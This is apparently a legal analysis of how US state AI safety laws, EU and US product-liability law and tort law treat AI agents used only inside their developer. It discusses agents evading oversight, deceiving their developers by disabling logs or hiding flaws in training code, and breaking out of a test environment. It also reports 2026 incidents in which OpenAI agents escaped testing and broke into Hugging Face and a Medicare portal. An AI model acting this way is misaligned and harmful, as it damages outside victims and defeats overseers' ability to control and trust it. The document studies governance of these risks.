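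- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition lists "use" separately from "deployment", so it covers risks from models that never leave the company. It excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

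Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risk. Under paragraph (10), the framework must cover risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The invented company would have to explain, for example, how it guards against the agent hiding a flaw in training code from the engineers who review that code. Paragraph (7) requires the company to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft by insiders or outsiders.

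The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. A California State Assembly committee analysis observed that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but a company that promises little has few commitments for the state to enforce. The company must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it, so it cannot quietly weaken its promises later. Section 22757.12(e) also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

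### What counts as "extensive" internal use

Paragraph (4) requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". Illinois has since copied the phrase and doesn't define it either.

"Extensively" could refer to the number of staff who use a model, the computing power it consumes or how long it works unsupervised. These measures can give very different results. For example, five engineers running thousands of copies of an agent could use far more computing power than five thousand office workers who only use it to tidy up their emails. It is also unclear when the company must carry out the review, because internal use often grows gradually, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6, and a company may never make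 a single decision to start using a model extensively.

There is a good argument for leaving the word undefined. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. A fixed threshold, such as a hundred users, would soon have gone out of date as small teams began to direct large numbers of agents, and companies could have stayed just below it. The word also appears in a list of things that a company's framework must describe, so the company can be expected to give it some meaning in a public document and then act accordingly.

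The company decides what "extensive" means, so it could define the term so narrowly that almost no use qualifies. The state would then have to argue that the framework did not properly address the subject at all. The invented company could hardly claim that its own use is not extensive, because its agent writes code for its next main product.

Only the required review before internal use depends on whether that use is extensive. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries to the state apply to internal use of any size.

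New York is best placed to settle the meaning, because section 1429 of the RAISE Act gives its regulator a general power to make rules. SB 53 gives California's regulator no comparable power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

### Summaries for the state

Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

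A company must follow its framework, which has to describe how it assesses internal-use risk, so a company that assessed nothing would probably be in breach of the framework. It would not seem to breach the requirement to summarise "any assessment", because it would have nothing to summarise.

It is less clear what happens to a summary once the regulator receives it. SB 53 expressly lets the Office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that permission does not mention internal-use summaries. The Office's annual report covers only incidents, so a worrying summary might never reach anyone able to change the law. New York's law is better on this point because it lets the regulator share summaries with other public bodies. In all three states, the regulator receives summaries without the underlying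 test data, which limits what it can learn.

### Whether a break-in without injuries has to be reported

Section 22757.13(c) requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer must also state in its report whether the incident was connected with internal use, so the legislature expected unreleased models to cause some incidents.

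Suppose the invented company's agent, acting on its own, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. Cleaning up costs the victim $5 million, and nobody is injured. The law recognises four types of critical safety incident:

| Type of incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because there were no injuries |
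| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not, because the damage is far below $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because there were no injuries |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly, if the agent hid its activity from the company |

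The second type depends on when a catastrophic risk materialises. The definition of catastrophic risk depends on the scale of the outcome, so the more natural reading is that the risk has not materialised until the damage reaches that scale. A lawyer could still argue that the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack materialises whenever such an attack takes place, and that any resulting harm is then reportable.

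Only the fourth type could realistically lead to a report, and it depends on facts that perhaps only the company knows. The agent must have deceived its own developer. Using deception to get past the victim's login page would not be enough, but switching off the agent's activity logs or giving the developer's engineers a false account of its work might be. The company would also have to accept that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", so it would probably not apply if an agent unexpectedly deceived testers who were measuring its hacking skills.

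When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames this on the decision to settle for a narrower law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Their 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it doesn't apply to an event outside the definition. The state might still learn of the break-in from the next internal-use summary, if the company had reassessed its risks by then. That summary could come three months later and might not describe what happened.

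### Protection for employees who report concerns

Employees may be the best source of information about internal use, since outsiders see little of it. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting certain concerns, or from using a contract to prevent the report. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

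SB 53 protects reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It does not list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the internal-use summaries. If an employee knows that a summary is false and tells the Office, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, may protect that report.

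If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The invented company's directors should therefore already be receiving any concerns about the agent that staff have raised through this channel.

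The main limit on the whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility. At the invented company, the safety team would qualify, but the engineers who work with the agent every day might not, unless managing its risks is part of their job. Engineers who don't qualify would have to rely on the general whistleblower law.

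The Labor Code defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly. Its definition applies to all foundation models and includes the theft of model weights that causes property damage but no injuries. This may mean that a few more employees are covered, but it does not add to what the company has to report.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's official code page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The Act has the same internal-use duties as SB 53, with a few changes of wording. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and the company needs the regulator's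 agreement to send summaries less often than every three months.

New York's main addition is registration. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A company therefore can't avoid the requirement by keeping its models internal. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The company must renew it every two years or when the information materially changes, and must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement does not have to list the company's models, so the regulator won't learn from it which ones the company runs internally.

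Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's bill record, *IL SB0315*. The governor signed the bill in July 2026. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires annual registration from 1 January 2027. The provisions on incident reports and internal-use summaries contain no later start date, so they presumably apply from then too. Companies do not need a framework under Illinois law until 1 January 2028.

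The grammar of section 10(e) leaves unclear whether companies need the state agency's agreement to choose a slower schedule for the Illinois summaries. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* interprets the section as requiring it, as New York's law does.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 2028 |
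| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or another schedule, probably with the state's agreement |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
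| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Illinois requires an anonymous whistleblower channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, as California already does in section 1107.1(e) of its Labor Code. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, mistakenly says that these requirements go beyond California's. California's rules are stronger in one respect, because only they include the burden of proof that favours whistleblowers. Illinois adds the state agency to the places where a whistleblower can make a protected report.

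### Whether the Illinois audit covers internal use

The independent audit is Illinois's most important addition. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) says. This does not mean that the auditor looks only at the framework document.

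The audit required by section 10(d) covers internal use, and it covers the company's actual practice as well as its paperwork. Section 10(d) requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means all of section 10, since the drafters used "subsection" when they meant a smaller part. Section 10 requires the company to review safeguards before using a model extensively (10(a)(4)), address risk from internal use (10(a)(10)), send the state internal-use summaries (10(e)) and follow its own framework.

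If the invented company were covered by the Illinois law, an auditor could ask for evidence that it had done what it promised in its framework about the agent. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the results.

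The audit tests only whether the company has substantially complied with section 10, so a company with a weak framework could pass while running a dangerous system. The auditor does not have to check compliance with the incident reporting and whistleblower protection rules, which are in other sections. The company publishes the report with redactions, and the state agency and the Attorney General are entitled only to a redacted copy. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is "deployed" plus five years, but the law defines deployment as supply to a third party, so it is unclear how long a company with only internal models must keep it.

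### Penalties

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, and only against large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents but don't face these penalties for failing to do so. The offences are much the same in all three states: failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Illinois also penalizes failure to arrange an audit. In New York and Illinois, the penalty for operating without a registration statement is $1,000 a day.

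The amendment cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of the original $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For the invented company, a $1 million penalty would be 0.05% of annual revenue, compared with the 3% it could face under the EU AI Act. The state could probably treat each missing summary as a separate violation, but the total would still be small. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the penalties.

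### California's first year

California has not yet published any figures on what companies have submitted under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General to produce one on employees' disclosures. The law does not require a count of internal-use summaries, so the public may not learn how many companies send them. As far as is publicly known, the Attorney General has not brought a case under the law.

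The clearest public allegation of a violation came from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. It claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law is supposed to let outsiders compare a company's promises with what it publishes, but they can do this only for released models. The summaries about internal use are confidential, so only the company and the state can make the same comparison there.

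The Hugging Face break-in did more to change opinion. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including mandatory independent checks and wider incident reporting. Their recommendations, announced on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and development, including of models that no one outside the company had yet used. The announcement also refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models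 escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If most of these caused no injuries, companies probably did not have to report them under SB 53, and the first annual report may include little about them.

Singer and colleagues published their Carnegie report a few days before those recommendations. They regard SB 53 as a necessary first step and argue that California's early decisions will shape how it manages AI risk for years. The state must mainly decide which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in frameworks, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. They also want it to get better at evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare in case AI takes over AI research entirely. The break-in supports their point about the need for incident information, and fully automated research would take place mostly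 inside the companies. Some of the people involved in the report are now close to the law's operation. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

The report describes the law as one under which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. These checks are weak for internal use. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company or to demand the assessment behind a summary, and Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either California's law or New York's. The Attorney General can sue a company but first needs a reason to suspect a violation, and outsiders have few reasons to suspect one when a system is used only internally.

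California has passed two laws on AI auditing that may eventually help, though neither requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, with criteria for choosing them due by 1 May 2027, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors from 2029 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The governor's recommendations would go further, but most need new legislation. Moses notes that California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass unless two-thirds of legislators agree to speed them up. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin.

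## Testing product-safety and product-liability law

Product-safety law controls what companies may sell, and product-liability law makes them pay when a defective product hurts someone. Both usually apply only when a company has supplied the product to somebody. Under that test, the invented company's agent is outside the consumer-safety rules in both the United States and the EU, and outside American strict liability. The main exception is the EU's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026 and probably covers a system that only its maker uses.

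### Why supply matters

American courts developed strict liability for products in the middle of the twentieth century. Their main reason was that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and add the cost to its prices, while a single injury can ruin a consumer. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a report from a non-profit body of lawyers and academics, adds that a manufacturer has a chance to remove defects before it hands a product over for someone else to use.

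Both reasons are weaker for an internal system, because it has no buyers to share the cost and its maker can watch it and switch it off. But a stranger harmed by such a system is worse off than most consumers, because the stranger got no benefit from it, had no chance to avoid it and may not know it exists.

### Safety rules for consumer products

The US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 lets a federal commission set safety standards, order recalls and demand reports of dangerous defects. It applies only to consumer products, and a lawyer would check the agent against the definition in four steps:

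1. The product must be an "article". Software on its own may not be one, but the later steps make it unnecessary to decide.
2. The maker must have produced or distributed it for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's personal use, consumption or enjoyment, in a home, a school, in recreation "or otherwise". The company built the agent for its engineers to use at work.
3. The Act excludes articles that companies do not customarily produce or distribute for consumers. An in-house research agent fits that exclusion well.
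4. The duty to report defects covers only products distributed in commerce, which means sold, introduced into commerce or held for sale. The company has done none of these.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988) leads to the same result. It defines a product as an item supplied or made available, whether or not for payment, that consumers are meant to use or are reasonably likely to use. A consumer is a person acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. Even if giving the Dublin engineers access to the agent counts as supply, they use it for their jobs, so they are not consumers. The regulation's main duty also applies only to products that a company places or makes available on the market.

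The company could weaken its position by letting staff use the agent at home for their own purposes. Staff would then be acting as consumers, and the company would have to argue that an employee perk is not supply on a market. How dangerous the agent is does not matter under either law.

### Strict liability in the United States

Section 1 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, covers anyone in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products who sells or distributes a defective one that causes harm. A Restatement is not law, and the European Law Institute notes that most states still follow an older version from the 1960s. That version also applies to sellers, so the difference doesn't matter here. Distribution can include leases and free samples, but in each case the company provides the product to someone else in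 a commercial transaction, which an employer doesn't do when it gives its own staff a tool to work with.

American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. Section 19 of the 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a user known as K.G.M. for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the risks.

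The Los Angeles verdict is weak evidence that software is a product. A jury's verdict sets no precedent, and the European Law Institute describes the finding as "defective and/or negligent design", so it is unclear how much the finding depended on product law. In 2025, one federal appeals court allowed a design claim against Twitter to continue, and another blocked a claim about Meta's algorithm. Those rulings concerned a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so they don't settle whether software is a product either.

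The dispute over whether software is a product hardly matters for an internal system. All these cases involved services that companies offered to the public. Section 19 makes commercial distribution part of the definition of a product, so even if every American court accepted that software can be a product, the hypothetical company could still answer that it had not distributed any.

### The EU directive

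The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, as the European Parliament's summary still does, but a correction in May 2026 changed it. Without the correction, neither directive would have covered a product first supplied on 9 December, because the old one covers only products from before that day.

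Member states must write the directive into national law and, with a few exceptions, may not make its rules stricter or weaker. Irish law would therefore apply the same tests to the Dublin team as German or French law would. According to *Germany* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, Germany's bill had its first reading on 4 March, and the government planned for it to take effect on 9 December.

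If the Dublin team started using the agent before that date, the 1985 directive governs that version, but the European Union's new directive may soon govern a later one. Under Recital 40 of the new directive, a company puts a product into service again when it substantially modifies the product through a software update, or when the product is an AI system that changes substantially through continuous learning. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. An update that let the agent start training runs without approval could meet this test.

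Article 4(1) of the directive lists software as a product, a point disputed in American law, and Recital 13 gives AI systems as an example. The directive does not treat information, including "the mere source code of software", as a product. The agent is therefore a product, but the code it writes is probably not one until it becomes part of software that someone runs.

### Whether first use by the maker counts

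A manufacturer is not liable under Article 11(1)(a) if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The invented company has clearly not placed the agent on the market. Under the directive, a product goes into service when someone first uses it in the Union for business, whether or not anyone pays, provided nobody has already placed it on the market. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this one does not mention supply.

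On the broad reading, the company put the agent into service when the Dublin team first used it for work. Article 4(10)(c) supports this reading by defining "manufacturer" to include anyone who develops a product "for their own use". Including these developers would make little sense if they were all then excused because they had supplied nothing.

In *Veedfald* (2001), the European Court of Justice rejected a defence based on internal use. A Danish hospital had flushed a donated kidney with a defective fluid made by another hospital's dispensary, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The district that owned both hospitals argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, the test under the 1985 directive, because the fluid was strictly for internal use. The court held that it made no difference whether a hospital made the fluid or bought it. The European Law Institute believes that the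 definition of "putting into service" in the new directive preserves this result.

Germany's government also reads the directive broadly. In the official reasons for its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), it says that the ordinary definition of a manufacturer already includes those who make products for their own use, such as machines that a manufacturer installs or uses directly. It says the Article 11(1)(a) defence is meant for products that a third party took from the production process against the maker's will.

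On the narrow reading, a product must still reach the public in some way. Under Recital 50, a product is normally put into service when it leaves its manufacturer's control. In *Veedfald*, the court relied on the fact that the patient had to enter the hospital's "sphere of control" to receive treatment. Nobody outside the invented company comes to it to be treated by the agent. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-127/04* (2006), a press release on a vaccine case, also describes a product as in circulation once it leaves the production process and enters a marketing process.

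The European Law Institute questions whether *Veedfald* extends to software closely interwoven with a service, and suggests that it may matter whether the victim was directly exposed to the software's particular risk.

The broad reading is probably right. The vaccine case concerned the ten-year time limit for claims, which the court treated as a neutral rule. In *Veedfald*, by contrast, it held that courts must interpret a manufacturer's exemptions strictly. Both cases interpreted a phrase that the 1985 directive left undefined, and the new directive has replaced that phrase with a definition based on first use. Recital 50 describes only what normally happens, and several articles deal with manufacturers that keep control of a product after putting it into service. The Institute's doubt about services matters less because the company isn't using the agent to provide one. But the Court of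 Justice has not ruled on the new wording, and a judge could reasonably hesitate to extend *Veedfald* from patients to strangers.

The company would have a much better defence in three situations. If only the California staff used the agent, there would be no first use in the Union, even if the agent injured someone in Europe. If the agent escaped during testing, before staff started to rely on it, the company could cite the court's remark in *Veedfald* that the 1985 directive did not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, such as use before manufacture is complete. And if thieves stole the model before anyone in the Union had used it, this would be the kind of case the defence was mainly written for.

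### Who can claim, and for what

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, though an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, and data used for work even in part. It also excludes purely financial losses, and a privacy breach does not by itself create liability.

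These limits exclude much of the damage that an AI agent seems most likely to cause. The table assumes that the agent is defective and that the Dublin team put it into service by using it.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Breaks into another company's servers and copies files, costing $5 million to clean up | No, because the victim is a company |
| Deletes a person's only copies of family photographs | Yes |
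| Deletes a freelancer's files, which were partly for work | No |
| Damages a laptop that its owner uses for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Publishes someone's medical records | No, unless this causes a medically recognised injury |
| Shuts down a hospital's equipment and injures a patient | Yes |

A person whose photographs the agent deleted would get no compensation for the lost data if a free backup existed. The hacked company might still have a negligence claim under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

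### Proof and defences

The injured patient would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The company therefore could not defend itself just by showing that nobody had told the agent to attack a hospital.

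Article 9 may be the directive's most useful provision for people harmed by internal systems. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A patient could therefore obtain internal records that California's regulator has no power to demand under SB 53. If the company does not comply with the order, the court must presume that the product was defective. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut that presumption.

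If the defect came from software under the company's control, the company could not escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the agent went into service. It could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant to that defence.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Such claims don't depend on a system having been supplied, so the directive could have helped people harmed by internal systems. It would have made evidence easier to obtain and made it easier to prove that an AI system had caused the harm. The invented company might still have avoided the disclosure rules, which covered only high-risk systems. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes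 in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticised both liability proposals for concentrating on material harm and neglecting problems such as bias and financial loss.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in 2025. Fault-based claims over AI now depend on each country's rules of evidence, so someone harmed in Ireland may find a claim harder or easier to prove than someone harmed in Germany.

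### Defects that reach a product for sale

Product law can also apply indirectly, when an internal system causes a defect in a product the company later sells. Suppose the agent leaves a flaw in the training code, and the next model gives a customer dangerous medical advice as a result. The company is that model's manufacturer and has placed it on the market. The customer can claim for the model's defect without showing what caused it or knowing that the agent exists. The European Law Institute explains that a court can judge whether software is defective from how it behaves, without examining its code.

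It makes little difference that the agent is a tool and not part of the next model. That would matter more if a separate company had made the agent, because the directive makes a component's manufacturer liable only if the component is integrated into the product or connected to it.

In the United States, the flaw could be hard to classify as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the seller is liable for it no matter how careful the seller was. For a design defect, many courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The agent's flaw departs from what the engineers intended, but it is present in every copy of the model, as a bad design would be. A claimant would probably argue both, and could point out that omitting the flawed code was an obvious alternative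 design.

The company's best defence under European law would be that no known method could have found the flaw. This defence might succeed if the agent had hidden the flaw well enough. The indirect route also covers only harm that the sold model causes. If the agent broke into a hospital's network while writing the code, a patient injured as a result could not rely on the later sale of the model.

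### Proposals that might cover unreleased models

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. It looks at first as though it would cover internal deployment, because its definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own commercial use. But most of the claims it would create still depend on supply:

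- For strict liability, the claimant must show that the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution".
- For defective design, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative existed at that same time.
- For failure to warn, the claimant must show that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the system left its control.

A company that never distributes its agent never reaches any of these moments. A claimant might get around this by using the exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, which removes the need to prove a reasonable alternative. The reference to sale is in the same paragraph as that requirement, so a lawyer could argue that the exception removes both. A court might reply that it removes only the need to prove an alternative. The bill also covers financial injury, which the EU directive does not, but only individuals and attorneys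 general can sue under it, so the hacked company in the table could not bring a claim itself. The bill was still pending in June 2026 and will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier AI models products under state law and treat their developers as manufacturers. It covers anyone who has directed a training run above a suggested threshold of 10^26 operations, as the invented company has. Its definition of a deployer includes someone who uses a model for their own purposes. Harm to a resident of the state would be enough for the law to apply, wherever the model was running.

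The bill does not mention unreleased models. The main argument for covering them is that section 6 would make developers and deployers liable for harm from a defective model without requiring a sale. The factors for judging a defect also suit an internal agent, since they include whether people could realistically monitor and stop it. Section 4 would rule out the defence that the agent acted autonomously.

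The argument against applying the model bill to AI systems used only internally is that it works through each state's existing product law. Under section 7, courts would use "existing doctrines" to decide whether a model is defective, and section 9 describes the bill as a supplement to other law. A judge could conclude that the bill changes what counts as a product and who counts as its manufacturer, but keeps the rule that someone must have sold or distributed the product. The model bill gives claimants a better chance than the AI LEAD Act, but a company that uses its model only internally would have a serious defence under either. A legislature could remove most of the doubt by adding that the law applies whether or not anyone has sold or distributed the model.

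## Deciding who is liable when an internal system harms outsiders

A tort claim depends on harm, so the company can face one even if it hasn't sold or supplied anything. In 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers at least twice.

### Two break-ins in 2026

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It told the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. OpenAI said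 it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a bigger attack, and an internal-only research model played the largest confirmed part in it. About 700 agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

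Neither victim is known to have claimed compensation, but on 29 September a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. Its founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not acting (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

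California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua, he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

Australia is planning new law and intends to create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had disclosed the Medicare incident too slowly and in the wrong way.

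No court is known to have decided whether a developer must compensate an outsider harmed by an internal AI system. Lawyers must therefore rely on general principles and older cases about barges, gas leaks and chemicals.

### Duty and breach

The usual claim would be negligence. The claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates.

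The first step, showing that the developer owed outsiders a duty of care, is fairly easy. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty exists without a contract and covers careless development and storage of a model as well as careless release. One of their hypothetical cases resembles the Hugging Face break-in, which happened two years after the paper was published. In the hypothetical, researchers test a model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of machines.

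A developer has less contractual protection when an internal system harms a stranger, such as a hospital that the invented company's agent breaks into. Unlike most customers, the hospital has not accepted terms of use that cap damages or send disputes to private arbitration.

Since July 2026, it has been harder to argue that a company like the invented one could not have foreseen an attack on a stranger. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", and any developer that now gives an agent network access has two public examples of what can go wrong. The company's own safety framework would also weaken its argument, since SB 53 requires the framework to cover models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

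Breach will probably be the main dispute. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the invented company's agent had a 4% chance each year of breaking into another company's servers and causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss would be $200,000 a year, so the company should have paid for any isolation measure that would have prevented the break-in and cost less than that per year. In practice nobody can estimate P well for a new kind of agent, and L must include every loss the measure would have prevented, such as injuries at a hospital. But wide permissions and missing safeguards still matter under the formula because both increase the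 expected loss.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of its experimental models and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. LASST makes the more specific claim that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the break-in. If that is true, it may be the best evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI would have had a warning and a chance to stop.

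OpenAI could reply that testers have a good reason to remove safeguards. Testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. A court might therefore focus on whether the test environment was secure enough for a model without safeguards. The invented company would have a weaker excuse, because its agent is writing training code, which is everyday work that doesn't require removing safeguards.

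### Safety frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

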